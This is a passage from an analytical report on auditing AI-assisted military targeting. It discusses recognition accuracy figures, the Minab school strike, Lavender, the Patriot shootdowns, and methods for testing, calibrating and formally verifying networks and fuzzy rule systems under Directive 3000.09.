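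The test matters for the Army War College design because a rule that trusts a confidence of 90 would let most of these errors through. But the original account describes a test of an experimental program, so the result is not evidence about a weapon in service. Military Times went further than that account in 2026, when it wrote that the program had scored about 25 per cent "in real conditions".

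### Accuracy figures for Maven and from Ukraine

Military Times also repeats the main public figures for Maven's recognition accuracy, which come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The table lists them alongside the Air Force test results and a Ukrainian developer's estimate.

| System and date of the figure | Task | Result | Conditions | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental US Air Force program, 2021 | Recognising surface-to-surface missiles | About 25% | New sensor, angle and number of missiles | Not given |
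| Maven, 2024 | Identifying objects | About 60% | Overall | 84% |
| Maven, 2024 | Identifying objects | Under 30% | Bad weather, poor visibility and similar | Not given |
| Aero Center drones, 2026 | Capturing targets automatically | Under half | Camouflaged targets in Ukraine | Not given |

The lack of a figure for human accuracy in bad weather is a serious gap. Analysts presumably also do worse in fog. If their accuracy fell from 84 to 40 per cent, Maven's fall to below 30 would mostly reflect poor images, but if theirs stayed near 80, Maven's fall would show a particular weakness in the network.

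The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area. A network that marks 60 of them and nothing else has found 60 per cent of the tanks. Another network might mark 100 objects as tanks when only 60 of those objects are tanks. Reviewers would have to catch 40 false labels from the second network and none from the first, but a news report could describe either result as "60 per cent accurate".

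These figures are at least two years old, and the recognition models may be much better now, but no newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. It also reports that about 20 people using the platform in those exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That result measures staffing, not recognition accuracy, and faster access to data could produce most of the gain even if the recognition network had not improved.

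The Ukrainian estimate comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, who told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because they are camouflaged. He has a commercial reason to praise his product, so an unflattering estimate deserves some weight. But he gave no count, and he spoke about his own company's experience.

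Matviyuk's estimate and the Maven data may measure different errors, although Military Times treats the data as confirming the estimate. Matviyuk describes targets that the software fails to capture. Such a failure wastes a drone or leaves an enemy vehicle intact, while a false label can get civilians killed.

Unlike snow or a new sensor, camouflage is chosen by the enemy, who can adapt it to whatever the network recognises. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against uncovered targets. If he is right, the same network could perform well in one war and badly in another. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

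### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some staff there knew within hours that the strike was American. The fullest account of that investigation is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed officials and ran in the Los Angeles Times.

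Reports differ on how many people the Minab strike killed. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* for CNN. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a total of at least 168, so 168 appears in some reports as the number of children killed and in others as the total.

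The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Military Times, Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting, describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database's replacement is years behind schedule.

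The Decoder adds, citing the New York Times, that the targeting imagery was seven years old. If so, it probably showed the wall and the pitch. Newer images would have helped, but someone also needed to check the old ones for signs of civilian use.

Several later checks could have caught the error. Reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they see an anomaly, they can request software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether US Central Command used an optional process for vetting the intelligence behind a target.

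Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first attack, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to finalise each target. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. Bloomberg could not establish whether such a review would have raised doubts.

CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's reporting and says the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

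The UN mission, which is not a court, had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the mission found that the failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights.

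### What is known about AI's part

The early accounts mostly blamed people. In March, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command had created the coordinates from old information. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources said that AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed naval compound would have come from a list people had built over decades.

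Six months later, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. They said staff fed Maven the school's entry, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why.

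These accounts are compatible if people left a false entry in the database and software then helped move it quickly towards a strike. The staff's expectation is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings already existed. The warnings may have been in a different program, or senior officers may have dismissed them before the staff saw them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

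Nobody has publicly explained how Maven produced the recommendation. It could have come from a ranking formula, a language model or a simple filter on the database. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, but neither says that Claude put the school on the list. No public account says that a recognition network examined the site, and the strike did not require one, since Tomahawks can fly to coordinates that staff take from a database. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thinks this is almost certainly what happened.

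The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. EconoTimes quotes the retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a person made the final decision. Even if a person did, the software could still have played a large role, because an officer who approves a strike may rely on its recommendation. The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

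### Why better components would not have corrected the record

Suppose a threat evaluator contains the rule "if the site is a naval headquarters, its priority is high". The rule is easy to read, and most officers would accept it. The database describes the school as a naval facility, so the rule applies at full strength and gives the school a high priority. An auditor could check every step of the calculation without finding a mistake, because the mistake is in the input. The relief flights in the earlier example present the same problem.

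An accurate recognition network would not necessarily help either. If its labels are "tank", "ship" and "launcher", it has no label for a school. Even a network trained on buildings might classify a school as a barracks, because they can look similar from above. The pitch and play markings were better clues, and software that compared old and new images might have detected them.

A human analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but it made no difference because the note stayed in a separate tool. Even a perfect network would have left the database entry wrong if its alert had been stored in that tool. There was no reliable way for new evidence to change the entry or block the target.

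A rule based on the age of the information could have helped without any AI. Under such a rule, an analyst would have to check an entry before a strike if nobody had verified it for two years. The rule would have flagged the entry as not yet trustworthy, but it would not have revealed that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, the software already gave such warnings and commanders bypassed them.

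A fuzzy evaluator could also weaken such a warning by averaging it with other rules. For example, one rule might give a naval headquarters a priority of 100, while another gives any target with an old entry a priority of 0. If both apply equally, the average is 50, which may be enough to keep the school on the list when commanders want 1,000 targets in a day. An old entry should therefore block the target until someone checks the entry, however valuable the target appears. The block would protect civilians only if commanders could not easily override it.

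### Machine scoring of people in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, an Israeli software system that reportedly scored people as possible targets. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage.

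According to the investigation, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. But the officers said that the army changed the score a person needed to count as a target. Lowering that score would add people whose classification is less certain, so the error rate would probably be higher than in the sample.

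The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the person was a man. That check might reveal that a phone had passed to a woman in the family, but not that a man had no connection with an armed group. A recognition network's label for a tank is easier to review because the analyst can look at the image, while an analyst checking whether someone belongs to an organisation usually has no comparable evidence.

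The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria. Outsiders cannot test either version without the system's design, its results and the records of review. The public reporting also does not establish whether Lavender used a neural network, so it is weak evidence about neural networks in targeting.

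### Hand-written rules and the Patriot shootdowns

The clearest operational evidence about human-written rules comes from the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for this class were very broad because they covered many missiles used around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment had also probably failed, and the Patriot crew had very little time to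 question the classification.

Patriot's criteria were not fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules might have helped if the Tornado had been near the edge of the missile class, because a low degree of membership could have prompted a further check. But if the fuzzy set had been as broad as the original criteria, the Tornado could have had a high degree of membership and still been misclassified as a missile.

The case supports only part of the argument for readable rules. Experts could have examined the criteria before the war and noticed that they were too broad for Iraq, but the criteria were still in use. After the shootdown, investigators could identify the faulty part and say how to change it. Simpson's explanation for the Air Force network, that it had the wrong training data, is much less specific.

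Patriot is also a rare case in which the number of chances for error can be roughly estimated. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot units were deployed. It reasoned that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error could lead to a fatal mistake. The same applies to any automatic classifier that examines enough objects, whether it follows rules written by its designers or uses a network trained on examples.

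### The absence of known fuzzy failures

There appears to be no public report of a targeting incident traced to a fuzzy component. This is weak evidence of safety, because nobody outside the armed forces knows how often they use one, so outsiders cannot calculate even a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A system that completed 30 independent tasks without an incident could still have a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent, since a system that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 tasks without failing. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tasks without an incident.

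A failure in a fuzzy logic system might also be hard to recognise. If a badly chosen rule gave a harmless vehicle a threat score of 70 and an officer approved the strike, investigators might record an intelligence error or a human mistake without examining the rule. The faulty Patriot criteria became public after two British airmen died and their government held an inquiry, but a strike on a misjudged vehicle in enemy territory might never be investigated in that way.

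## Technical methods for auditing each component

Incidents become public too rarely to give a failure rate, but an auditor with access to a system can measure one. Auditing a recognition network mostly means running it on labelled images and counting the errors. With a fuzzy system, the auditor can also read the rules, use a program to search them for faults and sometimes prove that the output stays within a stated limit. A system that contains both also needs a test of how they work together.

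### How many trials an audit needs

If a network's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it labels n images without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such an error-free run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

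| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 3,000 trials with one error support a bound of only about 1 in 630. If the developer then retrains the network to fix that error, the trial count restarts at zero because the result is a new network.

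A network usually has to be much better than the bound to pass. A network with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Failure-free trials on grassland give no bound for a town. An auditor who wanted a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each of six kinds of terrain would need about 18,000 trials.

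### Lohn's two doubts about brittleness

A brittle system performs well within some bounds, but its performance drops sharply outside them. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) argues that neither behavior is certain for deep networks.

Neural networks may not work well enough even on familiar data. Safety standards sort functions into levels by how often they may fail. In IEC 61508, a standard used across industries, the levels for rarely used functions run from about 1 failure in 10 uses to 1 in 10,000. The best photograph classifiers of 2020 chose the right label less than 90 per cent of the time, which put them in the weakest level. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to meet even the least strict aviation level that sets a failure rate, one failure in 1,000 hours.

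The second doubt is whether networks break down outside their bounds. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of the image, each at ten strengths. Five ordinary networks mostly lost accuracy gradually as the degradation grew stronger. Many small obstructions reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction hiding the same share of the image, which suggests that networks may be poor at recognising vehicles behind branches.

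The first doubt still applies to radar, since the best network on the standard ATRNet-STAR test makes about 36 errors in 1,000 images. However, safety levels apply to whole functions, and Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts or give a person the chance to intervene.

The second is harder to generalise. Blur, darkness and viewing angle all vary by degrees, and the radar networks' accuracy fell steadily but steeply as the viewing angle changed. A move from open ground to a town has no obvious intermediate steps, and accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent with that change. Lohn also measured only accuracy, not confidence, and a gradual loss of accuracy is much less dangerous if confidence falls with it.

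Lohn proposed a new kind of safety level that sets acceptable failure rates at several distances from the training conditions. Researchers have since developed some of what this requires, including benchmarks that test each change of condition separately and better ways to measure confidence and unfamiliarity. But nobody appears to have published such levels for target recognition.

### Data audits and tests split by condition

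An auditor can find some problems before running the network, such as near-duplicate images in the training and test sets. Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so dividing them at random puts close copies in both sets and rewards memorisation.

Duplicates also distort the sample-size calculation. If an auditor's 3,000 clean trials were 1,500 images counted twice, as in the ATRNet-STAR total that Liu and colleagues report, the bound would be about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

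To check coverage, the auditor counts the images for each combination of vehicle, angle and terrain. For the ATRNet-STAR test of new scenes, the training set has 15,360 images from sandstone and 4,224 from bare soil, with no bare-soil images for 29 of the 40 vehicle types. The count cannot reveal wrong labels or conditions that nobody thought to list, such as camouflage netting. A large total does not guarantee good coverage either. Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, argues that what matters is whether the samples capture a target's important features across different angles, noise and clutter.

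The auditor then splits the tests by condition and measures accuracy in each cell that has enough images. To estimate overall accuracy, the auditor must weight these results by how often each condition will occur. If a fifth of a unit's detections came from new terrain and its network performed like Shaya's, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 96.8 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 82 per cent, and about 86 per cent of the errors would come from the new terrain. The enemy can change the share of detections that come from new terrain by moving, which would change the overall accuracy.

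The background-only and target-only controls described earlier belong in the same audit. They can show that the ground helps to identify a vehicle, but not that the network has learned a misleading cue on the vehicle itself. If the only T-72 in the collection carried a fuel drum and no other vehicle did, the target-only network would score well by recognising the drum. Heat maps might suggest this, and testing the network on images of the tank without its drum would confirm it.

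### Calibration tests

A calibration test groups detections by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of labels that are right. In this invented example, a network has labelled 1,000 vehicles:

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
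| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.021 |

The last column adds up to 0.033, which is the expected calibration error. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes this as the most widely used measure of calibration.

An error as small as 0.033 can hide a serious fault. Suppose the network labelled 40 of the 700 vehicles in the top group as launchers, with an average confidence of 0.96, but only 14 of them were launchers, a share of 0.35. The other 660 labels, of which 637 are right, almost completely conceal this. Calculating the error separately for each class would expose the fault, so an auditor should ask for those figures, especially for the classes most likely to lead to a strike.

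A well-calibrated network can still be inaccurate. If ten classes were equally common and a network gave each of them a confidence of 0.10 for every image, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its output would be useless for identifying what an image shows.

Engineers can often correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the network. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a network that decides whether an image contains a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and a correction with two fitted numbers made them less extreme. But *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that two established correction methods improved calibration on MSTAR only slightly or made it worse. An auditor therefore has to test the corrected scores too, on images not used to fit the correction.

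*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* also warns that a well-calibrated network can lose its calibration when conditions shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a method that tries to make each confidence level correspond to the same accuracy in old and new conditions. The method does not cover cases where the right answer for a given input changes, as it did for the relief flights in the earlier example. The random checks of high-confidence detections suggested earlier would help a unit in the field notice that its network is no longer well calibrated.

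### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to give a warning without needing the correct label. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles to test whether such warnings predict errors. The researchers work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor.

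They trained 50 copies of one network on simulated images with heavy noise added, each copy starting from different random weights. The network reduces every image to 256 numbers before it chooses a label. The detector compares these numbers with those of reference images that resemble the training data and measures the distance to the nearest one. It flags a new image if this distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of the reference images. The table gives the results for one of the four copies that Rainey and colleagues examined closely:

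| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Real, from similar angles | 30.3% | 79.9% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 88.6% | 67.5% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct label exists |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

In the first row, the detector flagged 1,238 images, but the network had labelled about 1,135 of them correctly, so analysts would have spent most of their time confirming good labels. The second row is more worrying because the network mislabelled 271 of the 1,345 real images and the detector missed about 143 of these errors, more than half. The warning still had some value, since the network's accuracy was 68.6 per cent on flagged images and 84.7 per cent on the rest.

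At the steeper angle, one copy of the network classified 26.3 per cent of the images correctly and another 80.7 per cent, yet the detector flagged more images for the more accurate copy. That test had only 114 images of two vehicles, so the exact figures are uncertain. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detection method is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

The perfect scores on photographs and noise offer only limited reassurance, because neither resembles a radar image of a vehicle. The test included no radar images of vehicles that the networks had never learned, such as the combine harvester. An auditor would have to test that case separately by leaving some vehicle types out of the training data.

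Lohn adds that a warning helps only if the system has a safe alternative. In the Army War College design, an analyst can take over, but a weapon that has lost contact with its operator may have no human to hand the decision to.

### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing means searching for the deliberately misleading inputs mentioned earlier, which are often altered too slightly for a person to notice. Majumder summarises such tests on MSTAR and a second radar dataset, where researchers also tried to make networks more robust by training them on altered images.

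These tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary images would not, but a pass shows only that the attacks the testers tried did not work. Lohn notes that attackers, unlike natural conditions such as snow, can change tactics to defeat a classifier, and that defences often fail when they do. Tests that only alter pixel values also leave out cheaper deceptions, such as decoys and netting, which need trials with real objects.

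### Checking a fuzzy rule base

This invented table gives nine rules for rating the threat from an aircraft on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell is one rule, so the top right cell means "if the aircraft is close and fast, the threat is 90".

| Range | Slow | Medium speed | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Medium | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Far | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The membership curves can leave a gap even though the table has no empty cells. If "close" falls to 0 at 40 km and "medium range" starts to rise only at 45 km, no rule applies between those distances, and an aircraft flying straight in at 450 knots would have no valid threat rating for about 22 seconds. A program can find the gap by testing every combination of range and speed, in steps of 1 km and 10 knots, and listing those for which all nine rules have zero strength.

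Contradictions usually arise when someone edits the rules. After a drone attack, an officer might add the rule "if the aircraft is close and slow, the threat is 80" without deleting the old rule that gives the same aircraft 10. The system would apply both rules equally, without reporting an error, and produce a rating of 45, which neither author intended. A program can find these contradictions by listing every pair of rules with the same or overlapping conditions and very different outputs.

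The program can also look for unexpected reversals. At long range, a fast aircraft gets a threat rating of 20 and a medium-speed one gets 30, although higher speed raises the rating in the other two rows. This may be a typing error, or the designer may have reasoned that most fast aircraft at that distance are airliners. The program can flag the cell, but only someone who knows the designer's reasons and the local air traffic can judge whether it is wrong.

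To test sensitivity, the auditor moves each membership curve slightly and recalculates the ratings. Suppose the change from "slow" to "medium speed" runs from 100 to 300 knots. A close aircraft at 200 knots belongs equally to both sets and gets a rating of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40. If the designer had placed the change 50 knots higher, the same aircraft would be slow to degree 0.75 and get 25. Moving the change from "medium speed" to "fast" up by 50 knots lowers the rating of a close aircraft at 400 knots from 80 to 75. The first boundary matters three times as much because the outputs on either side are 60 points apart instead of 20. An auditor can use these results to decide which curves need the strongest evidence.

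The last check is expert review of each rule. Several officers should write down their own rating for each cell before seeing the designer's, because it is easy to agree with a number already on the page. This is the only one of these checks likely to catch the rating of 10 for close, slow aircraft, which repeats the earlier mistake about attack drones.

A set of rules can pass the automatic checks and still leave much to examine, as a medical example shows. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) wrote rules for a care robot to follow when a patient refuses medicine. Nine rules use the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to rate the risk, and three more determine whether the robot accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. An automatic search for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant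 rules found no errors.

Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model based on expert knowledge. Their model lacked an input for the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine and a rule that used that input. After they added both, the model passed one of two test cases and failed the other, scoring 0.64 where the experts expected more than 0.70. The failure is easy to trace to the rule, which multiplies an input of 0.8 by a certainty factor of 0.8 and so could not have reached 0.70 in that case.

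### What a formal proof can cover

Testing checks only a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification is an attempt to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region. If the property is false, the verification program may return a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023) applies formal verification to a fuzzy system that controls units in StarCraft II, a strategy computer game. The system has 150 rules, which direct marines, a medical aircraft and a tank. The designers arranged the rules as a tree of small fuzzy systems because a single system with all ten inputs would have needed about 39 million rules. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, then fitted the rules and curves over 9,000 simulated fights.

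The trained system broke three of the four properties that Ernest and colleagues had written. One required the medical aircraft to give very low priority, defined as a value below 0.25, to a healthy marine who was not under attack. The verification program found a case with a value of 0.3. One rule caused the error, and changing its output from "low" to "very low" fixed it. After further corrections, the program proved that all the properties held.

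The tank example shows why the wording of a property matters. One property forbade any shot that would also damage friendly units. A version of the system that provably obeyed it held fire while the enemy surrounded a marine, and then lost the fight. A less strict property restricted shots only when the weakest friendly unit nearby had between 15 and 40 per cent of its health. In a demonstration, the tank killed a marine whose health was below 15 per cent. The proof still held, because the property did not cover the weakest marines.

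The proofs also cover only the controller, not how units move or take damage, so they cannot establish that a marine will survive. All three authors work for Thales, which sells the software they used. The trained model isn't public, so an outside auditor could not repeat the proofs.

A guarantee about rules can also depend on an estimate that is wrong. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree of 411 rules that predicts how many more flights a jet engine can make. By design, the prediction is zero whenever the estimated damage to any component reaches its maximum. But the sensors could not reliably detect damage to the fan. When the researchers tested the tree on engines with only fan faults, which they had held out of training, the estimated damage rose only part of the way to its maximum and the predictions stayed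 too high. The researchers structured the rules so that others could verify them formally but did not attempt a proof, and even a successful proof would not have corrected the estimate of fan damage.

Proofs about image networks are harder. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call network verification an open problem. A typical task gives a verification tool one image, a limit on how much its pixels may change and a time limit. The tool must prove that no permitted change alters the label, or find one that does.

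The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on each layer's output. Suppose a network's truck score for an image is 3 points above its tank score. If the tool shows that this lead stays between 0.4 and 5.1 for every permitted change to the image, it has proved that none of those changes can put tank ahead of truck. If the bounds are −0.2 and 5.6, the result is undecided, because the bounds may be wider than the true range. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, but the number of cases can grow so fast that it runs out of time.

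In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150 and an unfinished one scores zero. The large penalty is a sensible way to discourage false proofs. Because of rounding, a network may give slightly different scores on different software, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may affect the verdict on an input very close to the boundary.

Fuzzy systems are easier to verify because they are smaller and their inputs are named quantities, such as confidence. An auditor of the Army War College controller could state the property "a confidence below 45 never leads to minimum review" and check it for every position of the knob. Nobody knows how to write "a truck loaded with pipes" as limits on the values of 16,384 pixels, so proofs about image networks mostly concern small changes to existing images. A network that misclassifies a pipe truck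 as a launcher could pass such a test if it gives the same wrong label to every permitted version of the image.

### Testing the joined pipeline

The network, the controller and the people who review their output can each pass a separate test but still let errors through when they work together. Auditors can measure this most directly by putting known recognition errors into an exercise and counting how many the final officer approves. This is a fuller version of the test suggested earlier for the Army War College controller. The exercise must have no connection to live weapons.

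The auditors would mix wrong labels with a much larger number of correct ones, so that participants don't start to expect an error in every image. Participants would know that the exercise contained some errors, but not which detections they were. Half of the wrong labels could have moderate confidence and half very high confidence. With invented results, and the commander's risk tolerance set high, the outcome might look like this:

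| Confidence of the wrong label | Errors inserted | Errors sent to an analyst | Errors caught by the analyst | Errors that reached the officer | Errors approved by the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 16 |
| 97 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 60 |

The officer approved 8 per cent of the moderate-confidence errors and 30 per cent of the high-confidence errors. With 200 errors in each group, the margins of error are about 4 and 6 percentage points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

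The first row also helps show whether the analyst and the officer miss the same errors, which testing them separately would not. The analyst let through 20 per cent of the errors, and in the second row the officer, working alone, let through 30 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, about 6 per cent of the errors in the first row would pass both, or 12 out of 200, but the table has 16. This difference is small enough to be chance. A larger one would suggest that both people tend to misjudge the same images, in which case a second reviewer adds less protection than expected.

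The auditors also need to count the correct detections that people reject, since an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score in the table. They could repeat the exercise with every detection going to an analyst, to measure how much using the controller to save time reduces safety. In another version, they could insert false records like the one for the school in Minab into the target database.

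Each result applies to one version of the network, one set of rules and one way of working. Retraining the network could change which errors it makes with high confidence, and doubling the number of targets per hour could change how many errors the officer catches. Either change would be a reason to repeat the test.

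## Official reviews and who carries them out

An auditor can use these methods only with legal authority and access to the system. In military targeting, the people who have both usually work for the developer or for the force that wants the system. The table lists the reviews an American targeting system may face, though few systems face them all.

| Review | Who does it | What they can see | Whether the result is public |
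|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The company or laboratory that built the system | Code, training data and every test result | Rarely |
| Government acceptance | The service buying the system | Whatever the contract entitles the government to see | Rarely |
| Operational testing | The service's test organisation; the Pentagon's test office oversees major programmes | The system in realistic use by troops | A summary for some programmes, often without the details |
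| Legal review | Military and Pentagon lawyers | The design, the intended use and the available test results | Rarely |
| Approval for use | Three senior officials for certain autonomous weapons; normal acquisition officials for the rest | Test results and the legal review | No comment on individual systems |
| Monitoring | The service that owns the system | Data from the field, if units collect it | Rarely |
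| Investigation after harm | Usually the military itself | Strike records, including classified ones | Sometimes, often late and with parts removed |

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. No updated text appears to have been published by late October, so the January 2023 version still applies.

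The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Their technology and data sources must also be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them, but this requirement gives outsiders no right of access.

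Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

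Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a manned base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage only objects such as missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery defending an air base would probably qualify, although Patriot's overly broad criteria led to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

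Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

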